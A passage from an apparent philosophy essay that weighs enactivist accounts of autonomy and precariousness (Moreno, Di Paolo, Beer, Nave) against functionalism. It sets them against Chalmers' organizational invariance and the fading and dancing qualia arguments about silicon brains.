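Moreno's group would not welcome the functionalist label. They wrote that they were working towards a "material (and not merely organizational)" concept of autonomy, and they contrasted their notion of function with "abstract computational functionalism". They had in mind the field of artificial life, whose founder, Christopher Langton, wanted a biology of all possible life. *Artificial Evolution and Lifelike Creativity* explains that he hoped to achieve this universality by studying forms and organizations that stay the same across cases, instead of studying matter. Moreno, Arantza Etxeberria and Jon Umerez asked whether this was possible in the title of a 1994 paper, "Universality Without Matter?"

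Moreno pursued it with the biophysicist Kepa Ruiz-Mirazo. In *Metabolism and the problem of its universalization* (Moreno Bergareche and Ruiz-Mirazo 1999), they noted that theorists tended to define metabolism either as a closed network that produces components or as an apparatus for managing energy. They argued that it has to be both. On their definition, a metabolism continually maintains its own controls on the flows of energy that it needs to make its components. They concluded that the "computational metabolisms" of their day necessarily differed from real ones, because they involved a different type of causal relation. Moreno and colleagues later made the related complaint that, until shortly before 2008, most models of autonomy had ignored energy and so had hidden how a real organism's interactions with its surroundings depend on how it maintains itself.

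The need for energy is a real limit that follows from the definition of a constraint. Whether something is a constraint depends partly on whether it gives up energy or matter to a process, and a purely abstract organization has no energy to give up. But the limit is physical, not chemical, since electric currents and steam also carry energy. Boden (1998) similarly argued in *Is Metabolism Necessary?* that metabolism, in the sense that involves budgeting energy, rules out life in software. She thought a weaker sense of the word might allow some robots without any biochemistry to be alive.

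Ruiz-Mirazo gives another reason, from chemistry. In BBVA OpenMind's *Life and computing forcing an impossible idyll*, he distinguishes self-production from self-assembly. In self-assembly, components only move into a new arrangement, whereas a metabolism synthesizes new components that can react in ways the old ones could not. A robot that clicked standard modules together would only be assembling itself, however cleverly it did so. In *La biología sintética como desafío para comprender la autonomía de lo vivo*, Murillo-Sánchez and Ruiz-Mirazo (2016) also argue that because organisms are metabolic, anyone who wants to build one must work with molecules. They were writing about synthetic biology, where this is plainly true.

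Moreno and Etxeberria (2005), in *Agency in Natural and Artificial Systems*, add that in the simplest organisms, sensing and moving are metabolic. They work through the same material transformations as the processes inside the cell. In most robots, however, the motors and sensors have nothing to do with making the robot's parts. This objection applies to those robots, but a designer could answer it by making sensing and movement interdependent with the production of the robot's parts.

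Ruiz-Mirazo's *A universal definition of life* gives the most specific list of requirements. It defines living beings as autonomous systems capable of open-ended evolution, and requires them all to have an active, semi-permeable membrane, an apparatus for converting energy, and two types of large molecule, catalysts and records. Nearly everything on this list is defined by what it does. A catalyst is whatever speeds up a reaction without being used up, and a record is whatever stores information that later generations can use. The exception is "large molecule", which restricts the material, as "molecular" does for autopoiesis, but doesn't specify the chemical elements.

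These reasons support a narrower conclusion than the phrase "not merely organizational" suggests. They explain why few materials could realize closure, which is a question of chemistry, but they do not make any particular material part of the definition of closure. Even the timescales, which look like facts about particular molecules, matter to the definition only relative to one another. A creature that ran a thousand times more slowly than a bacterium could have the same circular dependence among its parts, provided that each part lasted long enough to do its work and the others could renew it before it failed.

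The group's remarks about artificial life fit this reading. Mossio and colleagues said that all known systems with the required organization are alive, but left open in principle that non-living systems might have functions. Moreno and colleagues wrote that if people ever brought about a truly autonomous system, it would matter more that the system was alive than that it was artificial. They doubted only that anyone could design such a system in every detail, because an autonomous system has to produce its own identity. A functionalist about whole organisms could agree with all of this. She would disagree with the group only if they denied that a system was autonomous even though it managed its own energy, synthesized its own parts and kept its constraints closed. None of the reasons they give would justify denying this.

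## Precariousness as Di Paolo's reason for rejecting functionalism

Moreno's group argued that few materials could support a living organization, but did not make any material part of the definition. In *Extended Life*, Di Paolo (2008) argued that the definition of autonomy already contains something functionalists cannot accommodate. An autonomous system must be operationally closed and also precarious, meaning that its processes would run down without the organization they sustain. Di Paolo thinks no functional description can capture precariousness, and he says this is where enactivism "most clearly departs from any form of functionalism".

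Di Paolo was answering Wheeler, who had argued that enactivism is incompatible with the extended mind because enactivists confine cognition within the organism. Di Paolo agreed that the two views are incompatible but denied that enactivists confine cognition in this way. He attributed the incompatibility to the functionalism of the extended mind. Its defenders use the parity principle to decide whether a notebook is part of someone's memory, so they rely on what we would already call cognitive in a head. Di Paolo compared them to doctors who have stopped believing in demonic possession but still consult an exorcist before every diagnosis. He added that the extended mind's defenders are liberal about materials but "human-chauvinist" about functions, since they take human abilities as the standard.

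A functionalist could accept this complaint and choose a role that doesn't take humans as the standard, as Gonçalves did with autonomy and adaptivity. Di Paolo's case against functionalism in general therefore depends on precariousness.

### Why closure is not enough

Di Paolo's main example of closure without precariousness is Bittorio, a cellular automaton. Varela (1988) had used it for nearly the opposite purpose in *Structural coupling and the origin of meaning in a simple cellular automation*. Bittorio is a ring of 80 cells, each either on or off. At every step, the same fixed rule determines each cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. Because the cells form a ring, nothing enters from outside, and Varela took this to be a simple form of closure.

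He then placed the ring in a random environment of ones and zeros. When a cell met a digit, it took on that value. Under some rules the encounter had no visible effect, because the ring either returned to a uniform state or went on looking random. Under others, it moved the ring from one stable pattern to another. Under one rule, a second encounter at the same cell undid the effect of the first, so only odd-length sequences of encounters changed the pattern. Nobody had programmed Bittorio to recognize odd sequences. Varela concluded that the ring's closure and its way of meeting the environment had together produced a minimal kind of meaning. He thought that if something so simple could have a world of relevance, then living cells and brains certainly could, though he didn't offer Bittorio as a model of any real cell.

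Di Paolo grants that Bittorio's stable patterns might count as closed, as might self-sustaining activity in an artificial neural network. But he objects that the rules driving these patterns do not depend on the patterns. We can check this in a smaller ring of six cells, where a cell will be on at the next step if exactly one of its neighbours is on now. The pattern on, on, off, on, on, off then lasts forever. Each cell that is on stays on because one neighbour is on, and if we switch that neighbour off, the cell goes off at the next step. But if we switch off all six cells, the rule still applies to every one of them and keeps them off.

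A bacterium has no such background rule, apart from the laws of physics and chemistry. If its network breaks up, nothing replaces its enzymes and ribosomes as they decay, and eventually the reactions themselves stop. Di Paolo says that such a system "produces its own preconditions" and blurs the distinction between what operates and what is operated on.

Di Paolo acknowledges that his verdict on Bittorio depends on counting the update rules as its processes. If we instead count each cell staying lit as a process, the lit cells in the small ring do depend on the network they form. His later work with the cognitive scientist Randall Beer is relevant to this ambiguity.

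### The argument from impermanence

Precariousness concerns what would happen if the network were absent but the physical situation were otherwise the same. Surgeons can keep a heart beating outside the body by pumping warm, oxygenated fluid through it, but the heart is no less precarious, because the fluid changes the situation. Precariousness also requires that each process need the others to continue at all, which is a stronger claim than that the processes influence one another.

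From this condition, Di Paolo's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The processes of an autonomous system would run down without the network they form.
2. The system therefore has to act against the natural tendencies of its own material.
3. What it has to do depends on what those tendencies are, so the form of its response depends on the material.
4. Precariousness is not a positive property of the material, such as rigidity or conductivity. It is the impermanence of whatever positive properties the system relies on.
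5. A functional account describes a system's operation independently of its substrate, and can capture only positive properties.
6. No functional account can therefore capture autonomy.

Di Paolo needs the claim that functional accounts capture only positive properties, but he leaves it largely implicit. He finds it paradoxical that the components that give an organism its form also threaten that form, because they always tend to fall apart. Life is "never fully safe and constantly buying time for itself", and without this danger there would be no life, only "indifferent permanence".

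Di Paolo defines functionalism broadly, as any attempt at a substrate-independent account of how a system operates. If his argument works, it therefore counts most directly against substrate independence, and autonomy could still be a causal role that only some materials can play.

Nor does the argument favour carbon. Di Paolo wants a definition of cognition that is "non-bio-chauvinist", and impermanence is hardly peculiar to biochemistry.

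### A glider in the Game of Life

Beer had used a pattern from another cellular automaton, the Game of Life, as a toy model of an autopoietic system. The mathematician John Conway devised the game, which takes place on a grid of square cells, each alive or dead. Every cell has eight neighbours, counting the diagonal ones. *Biological arrow of time* (2024) gives the rules for each step:

- A live cell with fewer than two live neighbours, or more than three, dies.
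- A live cell with two or three live neighbours survives.
- A dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes to life.

A glider is a pattern of five live cells. In one of its forms, three cells make a horizontal row, a fourth sits directly above the right-hand end of the row, and a fifth sits two rows above the middle cell. At each step two of the five die and two new cells come to life. After four steps the original shape returns one square away diagonally, so the glider seems to crawl across the board. It reminds people of an organism because it keeps its form while replacing its parts. *Self-Reference, Biologic and the Structure of Reproduction* (2015) adds that gliders can arise from a small random scattering of live cells, without anyone designing them.

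A glider is easy to destroy. If we remove the topmost cell from the form just described, the other four turn into a ring of six after three steps, and the ring never changes again. The glider is gone, although the board and the rules remain.

Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul fully worked out the glider's limits in *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles*. They treated each application of the rules to a cell and its neighbours as a process that produces, destroys or maintains something. They then traced which processes make which others possible, across every environment in which a glider can persist. The network has 352 processes and 5,912 dependencies. For 32 of the processes, the dependence runs only one way because they deal with "waste" that the glider sheds as it moves. The other 320 form a closed network.

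The team also counted the surroundings a glider can survive. There are about 144 quadrillion arrangements of 78 cells with a glider at the centre, and the glider lasts until the next step in about 183 trillion of them, or roughly one in 786. These limits follow from the glider's organization together with the rules of the game. No experimenter set them, as a modeller might by declaring a simulated cell dead when some chemical falls below a certain level.

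### Three kinds of fragility

In *The theoretical foundations of enaction*, Beer and Di Paolo (2023) analysed precariousness by distinguishing systemic, processual and thermodynamic fragility. They illustrated each kind with the glider and examined how the three are related. They concluded that each kind depends on which aspects of a system are built into its definition, and which emerge and would disintegrate without continual upkeep.

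Systemic fragility belongs to the system as a whole. Beer and colleagues, who take the idea from the 2023 paper, say that a system can have it only if its identity emerges from an underlying substrate into which it can decay. The glider qualifies. Its five-cell pattern emerges from the grid, and when the pattern breaks up, only the grid and some other arrangement of cells remain. A simulated organism that "dies" when its code marks it as dead would not qualify, because its identity and its death are both written into the program.

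It is harder to say whether the glider has processual fragility, which on a natural reading means that the component processes would fail without the network. A birth at a particular square happens only while the glider supplies exactly three live neighbours there. If these births are the component processes, they stop when the glider disintegrates. But the rule for births is hardwired and holds even on an empty board. In 2008 Di Paolo judged Bittorio by its rules, and by that standard the glider's processes are not fragile either.

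Thermodynamic fragility presumably concerns the energy and matter that a system needs to keep going. The glider in the standard game doesn't have this fragility, because live cells use no fuel. A square block of four live cells, left alone, will last forever without any supply of energy or matter. One could add fuel and decay to the rules, but whether simulated decay would make anything really precarious is a question about simulated chemistry in general.

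This analysis is more precise than the 2008 argument, but it also weakens that argument. Bacteria and gliders can both be fragile in one respect and hardwired in another. A bacterium relies on carbon atoms being able to form four bonds, which is a positive property of its substrate that remains when the bacterium dies. So it cannot be right that every positive property an organism relies on is impermanent. Di Paolo could restrict the claim to properties that the organism itself has to renew, such as the shape of an enzyme. But then bacteria and Bittorio both depend on something permanent, and they differ in how much of their organization needs upkeep.

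Systemic fragility also seems independent of material. People can play the Game of Life with counters on a board or with pixels on a screen, and removing the same cell destroys the glider either way. So if any kind of precariousness is a problem for functionalists, it must be the processual or the thermodynamic kind.

### Decay as part of a causal role

Functionalists have a direct answer to Di Paolo. "Would run down unless the network renewed it" is itself a causal condition, of the same general kind as "tends to cause wincing". We can add it to the Ramsey sentence for operational closure:

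∃P₁ … ∃Pₙ (the conditions for closure hold, and for every Pᵢ, if the network were absent and conditions were otherwise the same, Pᵢ would run down)

The new clause says what each process would do in certain circumstances. It does not mention any material.

A role that involves an absence is not unusual either. For example, a dead man's handle stops a train unless the driver keeps hold of it. Engineers define the device by what happens when the driver lets go, and they can build it from levers or electronics.

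We can even put a number on impermanence. Let x be the amount of some enzyme in a cell, p the rate at which the cell makes it, and k the fraction of it that decays per unit of time. Then:

dx/dt = p − kx

The amount of enzyme stays constant at p/k. If the network fails, p drops to zero and the enzyme disappears at a rate set by k. If its half-life is one hour, less than a thousandth remains after ten hours. A component is precarious if k is greater than zero and p depends on the network. Many substances fit this definition, and k is as much a causal property as the stiffness of a camshaft.

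Di Paolo would presumably say that this equation describes one way of decaying, whereas he meant the impermanence of any property the system relies on. But a functionalist can generalize in the same way, by saying that whatever properties the network relies on and has to renew, they would not last without it. Role functionalists already treat pain like this. For them, being in pain is having some state or other in the right role, which isn't a positive property of any particular material. Di Paolo is right that precariousness is not a material property like conductivity, but this doesn't distinguish it from functional properties.

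Precariousness is also widespread, and alone it requires very little of a material. *Motility at the origin of life* (2013) reports Nathaniel Virgo's argument that simple dissipative structures, which last only while energy or matter flows through them, share many properties of living organisms. These structures include patterns that form when chemicals react and spread. They are individuals of a sort, they are precarious, and they need no membrane.

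The precariousness requirement still excludes something that most functionalists would allow. Imagine two robots with exactly the same history, both of which constantly rebuild their own parts. One robot's parts would soon crumble without this work, while the other's would last for a million years. The robots differ only in what would have happened if they had stopped the repairs. Di Paolo would call only the first robot autonomous, but an ordinary functionalist about pain or belief would see no reason to treat them differently. Functionalists also define causal roles partly by what a state would do in circumstances that may never arise, so they can only ask why this particular difference should matter to a mind. Di Paolo takes his answer from Jonas, who held that nothing could matter to a being that was never at risk.

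### What the material contributes to the response

Di Paolo's best reply is in the third step of his argument, where he says of a precarious system's response that "its very form depends on the specific material precariousness it is fighting against". This is stronger than the claim that the system needs material resources, which a functionalist could accept because any physical system far from equilibrium needs them.

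His example of the water boatman, which he gives for a different purpose, shows what this could mean. This insect breathes underwater by trapping air bubbles among tiny hairs on its abdomen. As it uses up the oxygen in a bubble, more enters from the water, so the bubble can last a long time. This arrangement of hairs, bubbles and diving makes sense only for a body that fails without oxygen, and it works only because of how gases pass between air and water. A machine that failed through rust would need a very different arrangement, and might have to keep oxygen out.

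If this is typical, we cannot first specify a role and then ask which materials could play it, because how a material breaks down helps determine what the role has to be. Someone building a silicon bacterium by copying the roles in a real one would find many of them useless. For example, a chaperone, a protein that helps other proteins fold correctly, has no job in a body without proteins. The builder would also have to add roles not found in any real bacterium to deal with whatever goes wrong in silicon.

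The reply succeeds against a functionalist who expects organisms made of different materials to have all the same functional roles. If it is right, some mental states are also harder for such organisms to share. Thirst is plausibly one of them, because it tracks a need for water, and a creature whose body did not depend on water would not have that need. Beliefs about the weather are less closely tied to how a body decays.

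But this is also what a functionalist would predict, since creatures with different needs have states with different causes and effects. One description would still fit the water boatman, the bacterium and the rust-fighting machine, namely that each has to counter the particular ways its own parts fail. Di Paolo cannot dismiss that description as too abstract to matter, because it is close to his own definition of autonomy, which he intends to apply beyond familiar species. So precariousness separates him from functionalists who think the durability of a system's parts is irrelevant, but it gives him no reason to reject a functionalism about whole organisms that includes the tendency to decay among the causal relations it requires.

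Di Paolo and Thompson have also warned that the label "autopoietic enactivism" may mislead, because notions such as autonomy extend the original theory and perhaps depart from it. Precariousness departs from that theory less than it seems to, because the condition it adds to Maturana and Varela's relational definition is also relational.

### Nave's robot and swingball

Functionalists can object that precariousness fits easily into their view, but some of Di Paolo's allies think his definition is still too abstract. In her University of Edinburgh doctoral thesis, *Every body's gotta eat*, Kathryn Nave (2022) shares his aim of showing how purposes are grounded in life, but argues that closure among precarious processes "fails to capture the mutual dependence between structure and dynamics" in organisms.

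Nave's counterexample is a robot that plays swingball, a game in which players hit a ball tied to a pole. The ball slows to a stop if the robot stops hitting it, and the robot's arm is triggered only when the ball swings past. Each process would stop without the other, so the pair seems closed and precarious. If engineers let the robot adjust its stroke to the wind, the pair even starts to look adaptive. Nave doesn't accept that the pair is an agent, and hardly anyone would.

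She finds two differences between this pair and an organism. First, neither the hitting nor the swinging helps to secure the robot's electricity, which comes through a power cord. Second, the robot, the pole and the ball all remain when the game stops. Only their motion depends on the supply of energy, whereas a living cell's structure depends on it too.

Britain's electricity control centre is a more realistic case. It balances supply and demand to hold the grid at 400 kilovolts, and it runs on electricity too, so a bad enough failure would eventually cut off its own power. But its transistors and copper wires would survive the blackout, so it could carry on as before when the power returned. A bacterium cut off from its supplies loses the enzymes and membrane it would need to start again.

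Dormant organisms complicate this contrast, since freeze-dried bacteria can revive after years without metabolism. Nave could reply that freezing and drying suspend the bacterium's decay along with its activity. Under ordinary conditions, a bacterium that stopped metabolizing without preparing for dormancy would fall apart, whereas a switched-off robot would not.

An enactivist could also defend Di Paolo by returning to Bittorio, which he excluded because the rules that produce its patterns do not depend on the patterns. Likewise, the robot's motor and program make the hitting possible but do not depend on it for their existence, so he could exclude the swingball game for the same reason. Nave's example therefore counts against the wording of the definition more than against the thought behind it. The wording mentions only processes, so it lets us treat the robot's body as background that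 we need not explain.

Nave recommends that enactivists adopt closure of constraints instead, because its definition includes this background. The robot's arm is a constraint on the hitting, but nothing in the game rebuilds the arm, so the pair doesn't meet the definition. Nave makes the same point in the introduction to her later book, *A Drive to Survive*, which is about the free energy principle, Karl Friston's proposal that living things persist by avoiding surprising states. In a passage that the host reads aloud in Brain Inspired's podcast interview *BI 242 Kathryn Nave*, she writes that organisms are special because the structures that channel their energy flows are "themselves reciprocally dependent on those flows".

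This condition is stricter than Di Paolo's, but functionalists about whole organisms can still accept it. Nave's other criticism could damage functionalism more. She thinks that machines, however complicated, ultimately follow some fixed rule, and that organisms do not. Even *E. coli* can reorganize its metabolism, so she doubts that anyone could specify a network flexible enough to survive such changes and specific enough to pick out one bacterium. She suggests instead tracing an organism through time by how each stage produces the next.

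If she is right, Maturana and Varela were wrong to think that a living thing lasts only as long as its organization stays the same. But functionalists need to explain only what makes a bacterium alive, not what makes it the same bacterium as yesterday. Closure of constraints gives them that explanation, since it allows the constraints themselves to change.

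## Chalmers' organizational invariance compared with autopoietic organization

Functionalists about whole organisms can include decay, repair and self-production among the causal relations they require. The best-known argument for conscious silicon brains also relies on a notion of organization, but it needs none of these relations. *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (Chalmers, 1995) defends the principle of organizational invariance. According to this principle, if a system has conscious experiences, any system with the same functional organization at a fine enough grain has experiences of exactly the same quality. Maturana and Varela used "organization" in a different sense, and replacing a neuron with a chip can preserve functional organization while breaking autopoietic organization. If the two senses were the same, enactivists would have good reason to accept conscious silicon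 brains.

### The principle

Chalmers specifies a functional organization by listing:

1. a number of components;
2. a number of possible states for each component;
3. the dependences among them, meaning how each component's next state depends on the previous states of all the components and on inputs to the system, and how outputs depend on those previous states.

For Chalmers, a physical system realizes a functional organization if we can divide it into the right number of parts, with states that depend on one another in the specified way. Nothing else about the parts matters, so a network of silicon chips could, in principle, have the same organization as a network of neurons. Putnam's tables gave the whole machine one state at a time, whereas Chalmers gives each part its own state. He calls two systems with the same organization functional isomorphs if they are also in corresponding states.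 The second condition is needed because a sleeping person doesn't share her waking twin's experiences, however alike their brains are.

For Chalmers, a description of a system's functional organization is fine-grained enough if it determines everything the system is disposed to do. He thinks the level of neurons is probably fine enough for the brain, though critics dispute this.

Chalmers' principle concerns the laws of nature in our world. He allows that an unconscious isomorph might be logically possible, but denies that one could exist under those laws. He calls his view nonreductive functionalism because it holds that organization guarantees experience but need not be identical to it. Role functionalists go further and identify experience with a functional property.

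Critics of functionalism had long relied on examples of strange systems that don't seem conscious. Ned Block imagined the population of China organized to do the work of neurons, and John Searle imagined a system of water pipes. Chalmers replied that it seems just as odd for 100 billion neurons to produce experience, yet they do. He devised his two main arguments to get past these conflicting intuitions.

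### Fading and dancing qualia

Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red. The fading qualia argument begins with someone enjoying a noisy basketball game:

1. Suppose that Robot, a silicon isomorph of this person, has no experience at all.
2. Surgeons could in principle turn the person into a copy of Robot in small steps. They replace one neuron with a chip that does the same local job, using tiny transducers to convert electrical and chemical signals into digital ones and back. When they replace a neighbouring neuron, the two chips can communicate digitally. If glial cells matter, the surgeons replace those too.
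3. Every system in the series has the same functional organization and behaves in the same way.
4. Somewhere in the series, experience must either vanish suddenly or fade.
5. If it vanishes suddenly, replacing one neuron can switch off a whole field of vivid experience. The laws of nature would then contain a jump unlike any we know of.
6. If it fades, there is someone halfway along, called Joe, who sees pale pink where the original person saw bright red, and hears a distant rumble instead of a roar. Joe still says that the colours are bright and the crowd is loud. If judgments are functional states, he also judges that they are. He is conscious and rational, yet wrong about nearly everything he experiences.
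7. Both outcomes are implausible, so Robot is probably conscious.

Searle had suggested a different outcome, in which the patient wants to cry out that he is going blind as chips replace his neurons, but hears his own voice calmly reporting a red object. Chalmers answers that nothing in the system could produce this new desire, because the remaining neurons are doing what they always did and Searle would hardly attribute it to the chips.

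Some real patients deny that they are blind, so people can be badly wrong about their own experience. Chalmers replies that these patients' reasoning is impaired, while Joe's works as well as anyone's.

The argument leaves open whether a silicon isomorph might see blue where a person sees red, since such a system need not be wrong about how vivid or varied its experiences are. Chalmers addresses this possibility with his dancing qualia argument. If we turn the person into the isomorph in ten stages, at least one stage must make a noticeable difference, so there are two systems that differ in no more than a tenth of their parts and have noticeably different experiences. Suppose one of them is a patient. Surgeons build a silicon copy of the circuit in which the two systems differ, install it beside her own circuit and add a switch. Flipping the switch makes her the same as the other system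 in all relevant respects, so an apple that looked red now looks blue, and flipping it back and forth makes the colours dance. But her functional organization never changes, so she is never disposed to say that anything odd has happened. Chalmers finds it very hard to believe that someone could pay full attention to an apple and miss this change.

Chalmers originally thought the dancing qualia argument was stronger than the fading qualia argument, but he has since changed his mind (Mogensen 2025, *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*).

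### Changing state and producing parts

Enactivists and Chalmers both put organization before material, but they start from different models. Peter Godfrey-Smith's *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism* describes how computation replaced life as philosophy's concept for linking the mental to the physical, after artificial intelligence made some aspects of cognition seem possible in machines that plainly weren't alive. Chalmers' definition of organization belongs to this computational tradition. The components it describes change state, whereas those of an autopoietic system also come into existence and decay.

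The simplified bacterium with three constraints shows the difference. Its ribosomes renew the enzyme, the enzyme renews the membrane, and the membrane renews the ribosomes. Let e, r and m equal 1 when the enzyme, ribosomes and membrane are in working order, and 0 when they are not. If we ignore the different timescales, the next state of each is:

e′ = r, r′ = m, m′ = e

We can wire up three lamps to follow the same rules. If all three are lit, they stay lit. If we hold the enzyme lamp off, the membrane lamp goes out, then the ribosome lamp, and all three stay off after we release it. A drug that disabled the bacterium's enzyme would have corresponding effects in the same order. By Chalmers' definition, the lamps and the model bacterium share this functional organization. But the bacterium has lost its working parts, while the lamps are intact and only switched off. Adding a lamp for every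 molecule in the cell would make the match more detailed, but still no lamp would produce another.

Biologists have had a similar disagreement over the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, who described systems by how their variables change from one state to the next. Some see autopoiesis as a continuation of his work. Bich and Arnellos disagree, because they think the two frameworks rest on different and often incompatible assumptions.

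Chalmers also fixes the list of components in advance, whereas a cell's components come and go. We could treat places as the components, like the squares in the Game of Life, and the presence or absence of a molecule as a state of each place. This description would record every appearance and disappearance, but it would not distinguish a place where a reaction has made a molecule from one where a lamp has come on.

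Chalmers points out that the molecules in our brains change all the time while their functional roles stay the same. If experience depended on such details, he argues, our qualia might be dancing constantly without our noticing. He concludes that the only principled place to draw a line is at the functional level. An enactivist can draw another principled line, at self-production. A neuron that replaces its own proteins continues to produce itself, so the autopoietic organization survives. But if a surgeon replaces the neuron with an inert chip, that part of the body no longer produces itself. Ordinary molecular turnover therefore gives the enactivist no reason to expect dancing qualia.

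Preserving one kind of organization does not guarantee preserving the other. A child who learns to read acquires new dispositions, and so a new functional organization in Chalmers' sense, but keeps the same autopoietic organization. A patient who has a neuron replaced with a chip keeps her dispositions, but the chip does not rebuild itself as the neuron did.

Chalmers also describes a different kind of system from autopoietic enactivists, a brain connected to a body rather than a whole organism. His principle concerns conscious experience, while Thompson's theses about autonomy and adaptivity concern sense-making, which need not be conscious. An enactivist who thought consciousness was possible without sense-making could therefore accept both the principle and the theses. Few enactivists would want to say this, and Thompson's more recent claim that only life has mind rules out consciousness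 in any isomorph that isn't alive.

### What an organizational invariant is

Chalmers had written a more general account in 1993, later published as *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (Chalmers, 2012). He uses the term causal topology for the pattern of interaction among a system's parts, leaving out what the parts are made of and the means by which they affect one another. A property is an organizational invariant if every change that preserves causal topology also preserves the property. Such changes include moving the system, stretching it, replacing small parts with others that do the same local job, and replacing a mechanical link with an electrical one.

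Most properties are not organizational invariants. An aeroplane on the ground can have the same causal topology as one in the air, but only one is flying. If we gradually replaced the parts of a digestive system with pieces of metal that kept the pattern of interaction, the system would eventually stop breaking down food and extracting energy. Chalmers also says that a hurricane requires wind and air. A computer model therefore only simulates a hurricane, whereas he thinks a good enough model of a mind would be a mind.

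Chalmers defends this difference by dividing mental properties into two groups. Following Lewis, he defines belief, learning and perception by their causal roles, and argues that systems with the same causal topology will share them. Knowledge is an exception, because it also depends on how things are outside the system. Conscious experiences are not defined by their roles, so he needs the replacement arguments to show that they are invariants too.

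Autopoiesis is not an organizational invariant, as digestion shows. A bacterium that digests lactose uses the products to rebuild itself. If we replaced its enzymes with metal parts that changed state in the same pattern, the parts would not split lactose or make membrane. Weakening the requirement that components be molecules would not make autopoiesis invariant, because the three lamps don't produce components of any kind. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) likewise treats autopoiesis as a "materialised" special case of the more abstract models of metabolism and repair that the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen developed.

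Autopoiesis is still functional despite this result. A camshaft can be made of steel or ceramic, but a row of lamps with the same causal topology as an engine would not lift valves. Many causal roles involve a particular kind of work, such as lifting, pumping or producing, which causal topology does not specify. So a functionalist about whole organisms can still deny that Chalmers' sort of organization is enough for life or sense-making.

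Operational closure, by contrast, is an invariant, because it concerns only dependence. The lamps have it, since each stays lit only while another is lit. Whether precariousness is an invariant depends on the same ambiguity that affected Bittorio. If precariousness requires only that the lamps go out without the network, any system with the same causal topology is precarious in this sense. If it also requires the lamps and wiring to decay without the network, the circuit is not precarious. Enactivists who define autonomy by dependence alone are therefore much closer to Chalmers than those who require parts to produce one another.

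### Replacing a neuron without its metabolism

A living neuron takes glucose and oxygen from the blood and continually rebuilds its membrane and ion channels. The blood supply in turn depends on neurons that control breathing. A chip that copies only the neuron's signals takes no part in this rebuilding.

People become confused when their blood sugar falls very low, and they faint without oxygen. Chalmers' isomorphs have all the behavioural dispositions of the people they copy, so their chips would have to detect these shortages too and misfire at the right moments. The chips would reproduce the effects of a neuron's precariousness while their own parts were in no danger.

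An enactivist can accept a single chip as a very small prosthesis, since Thompson allowed that an artificial leg can become part of a person's purposive life. Replacing every neuron is harder to assess because the patient still has a living heart, gut and skin. Suppose the chips run on the patient's blood sugar and control her breathing. Their signalling and her metabolism then sustain each other, so the whole is operationally closed. The activity among the chips is also as closed as the activity among the neurons was. An enactivist who counted nervous systems as autonomous only because their activity is closed would have to count the chips as autonomous too. To exclude the chips, an enactivist could appeal to Montévil and Mossio's definition of closure, since the body doesn't rebuild them, or to Thompson's point that real nervous systems consist of autopoietic cells.

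The two views clearly conflict only if we keep replacing parts until no part of the body produces itself. By then it is disputable whether the replacements do the "same local job" as the originals, because part of a liver cell's job is to make proteins. But if the final machine matches the original person in everything Chalmers' definition covers, an enactivist who denies that it is conscious has to reject a step in the fading qualia argument.

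She might deny that any chip could copy a neuron's signals without also copying its metabolism. This would block the series of replacements, but it wouldn't contradict Chalmers' principle. As Mogensen notes, the principle is conditional, and it is consistent with the view that only systems made of neurons and similar cells can be isomorphs of a conscious brain.

She might instead accept that experience vanishes suddenly. Closure can be lost in one step, since removing one dependence from the ring of three constraints breaks it. The jump would then come at a principled point. Mogensen discusses a mathematical version of this idea by Sebastián and Martínez (2024), in which the vividness of experience, H, changes according to:

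dH/dt = LH + H³ − H⁵

Here L represents the number of active neurons, on a scale that includes negative values. When L is 0, H can remain steady at 1. As L falls towards −1/4, the steady value falls to about 0.7. Below −1/4 the only steady value is zero, so losing one more neuron can make experience collapse. Mogensen objects that Sebastián and Martínez give no positive reason to think that vividness obeys this equation, and that H still passes through every intermediate value on its way down. It is also hard to see why, on the enactivist view, one particular replacement should be decisive, because a living body has many overlapping dependences and people survive losing neurons. But if experience did vanish suddenly, nobody would be mistaken about it, because no subject would be left.

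A third possibility is to accept that Joe's experience fades but deny that he makes false judgments. Chalmers relies on a functional account of judgment when he says that Joe judges his experiences to be vivid. An enactivist can reject that account and say that judging is something a living being does as it makes sense of its world. As chips replace Joe's neurons, his sentences would then gradually stop expressing judgments, just as his experience fades. But nobody could detect the change, because Joe's answers, hesitations and brain-wide signals would all remain the same. This is a particular problem for enactivists, since Varela and Thompson wanted careful first-person reports to count as evidence about experience. Enactivists could say that reports become unreliable only in partly artificial brains, but they would have to rely on their theory for this exception, because no report could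 confirm it.

### Vagueness and holism

Mogensen offers biological theories a way to reject the argument without accepting either sudden disappearance or fading. He compares the series of brains to a bronze statue of Aristotle whose admirers gradually replace the bronze with gold. At some point it becomes indeterminate whether a bronze of Aristotle is still there, but the statue never becomes a bronze of anyone else. Similarly, the patient begins with a vivid experience of the basketball game. Later it is indeterminate whether she has that experience, but determinate that she has no other. In the end she has none. She never determinately has a faded experience that she mistakes for a vivid one.

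This requires borderline cases of consciousness, which many philosophers, including Chalmers, find hard to accept. Mogensen replies that what counts as brain activity is plainly vague, so anyone who thinks consciousness is a form of brain activity should expect borderline cases. His example is a theory that ties consciousness to neural tissue, but he says the argument is available to any theory that requires a biological substrate. An enactivist could replace "brain activity" with "the activity of a living body", which is no less vague.

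The argument also requires a kind of holism. Mogensen supposes that the parts of an experience are conscious only because they belong to a conscious whole. Otherwise, if the surgeons replaced only the neurons that carry visual information, one might expect the patient to lose her visual experience, keep her hearing, and wrongly insist that she can see. On Mogensen's assumption, the remaining neurons would not produce hearing on their own. This differs from ordinary blindness after brain damage, in which living tissue still forms an overall pattern that lacks visual information.

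Holism about experience should appeal to enactivists, who already explain sense-making by the organization of a whole organism. Chalmers also accepts a form of it, so he cannot easily object. But holism about experience does not follow from holism about life, because an organism can maintain itself as a whole while different parts of its brain produce separate experiences. Enactivists who use Mogensen's reply therefore need his assumption about experience as well as their own theory.

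Mogensen shows that even a sudden loss of experience might be less strange than Chalmers thinks. If someone writes a sentence about bright yellow socks again and again, pressing the pencil more lightly each time, the writing gets fainter, but the socks it describes stay equally bright until no sentence is left. The activity that carries an experience might weaken in the same way, without the experienced colours getting paler.

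Mogensen also reports a more direct reply from Block, who thinks something is wrong with Joe because the processes by which he reflects on his experience are misfiring. Chalmers calls Joe healthy because his functional organization is normal, but the dispute is about whether functional organization settles the matter.

### Bekkers and Ciaunica's prediction

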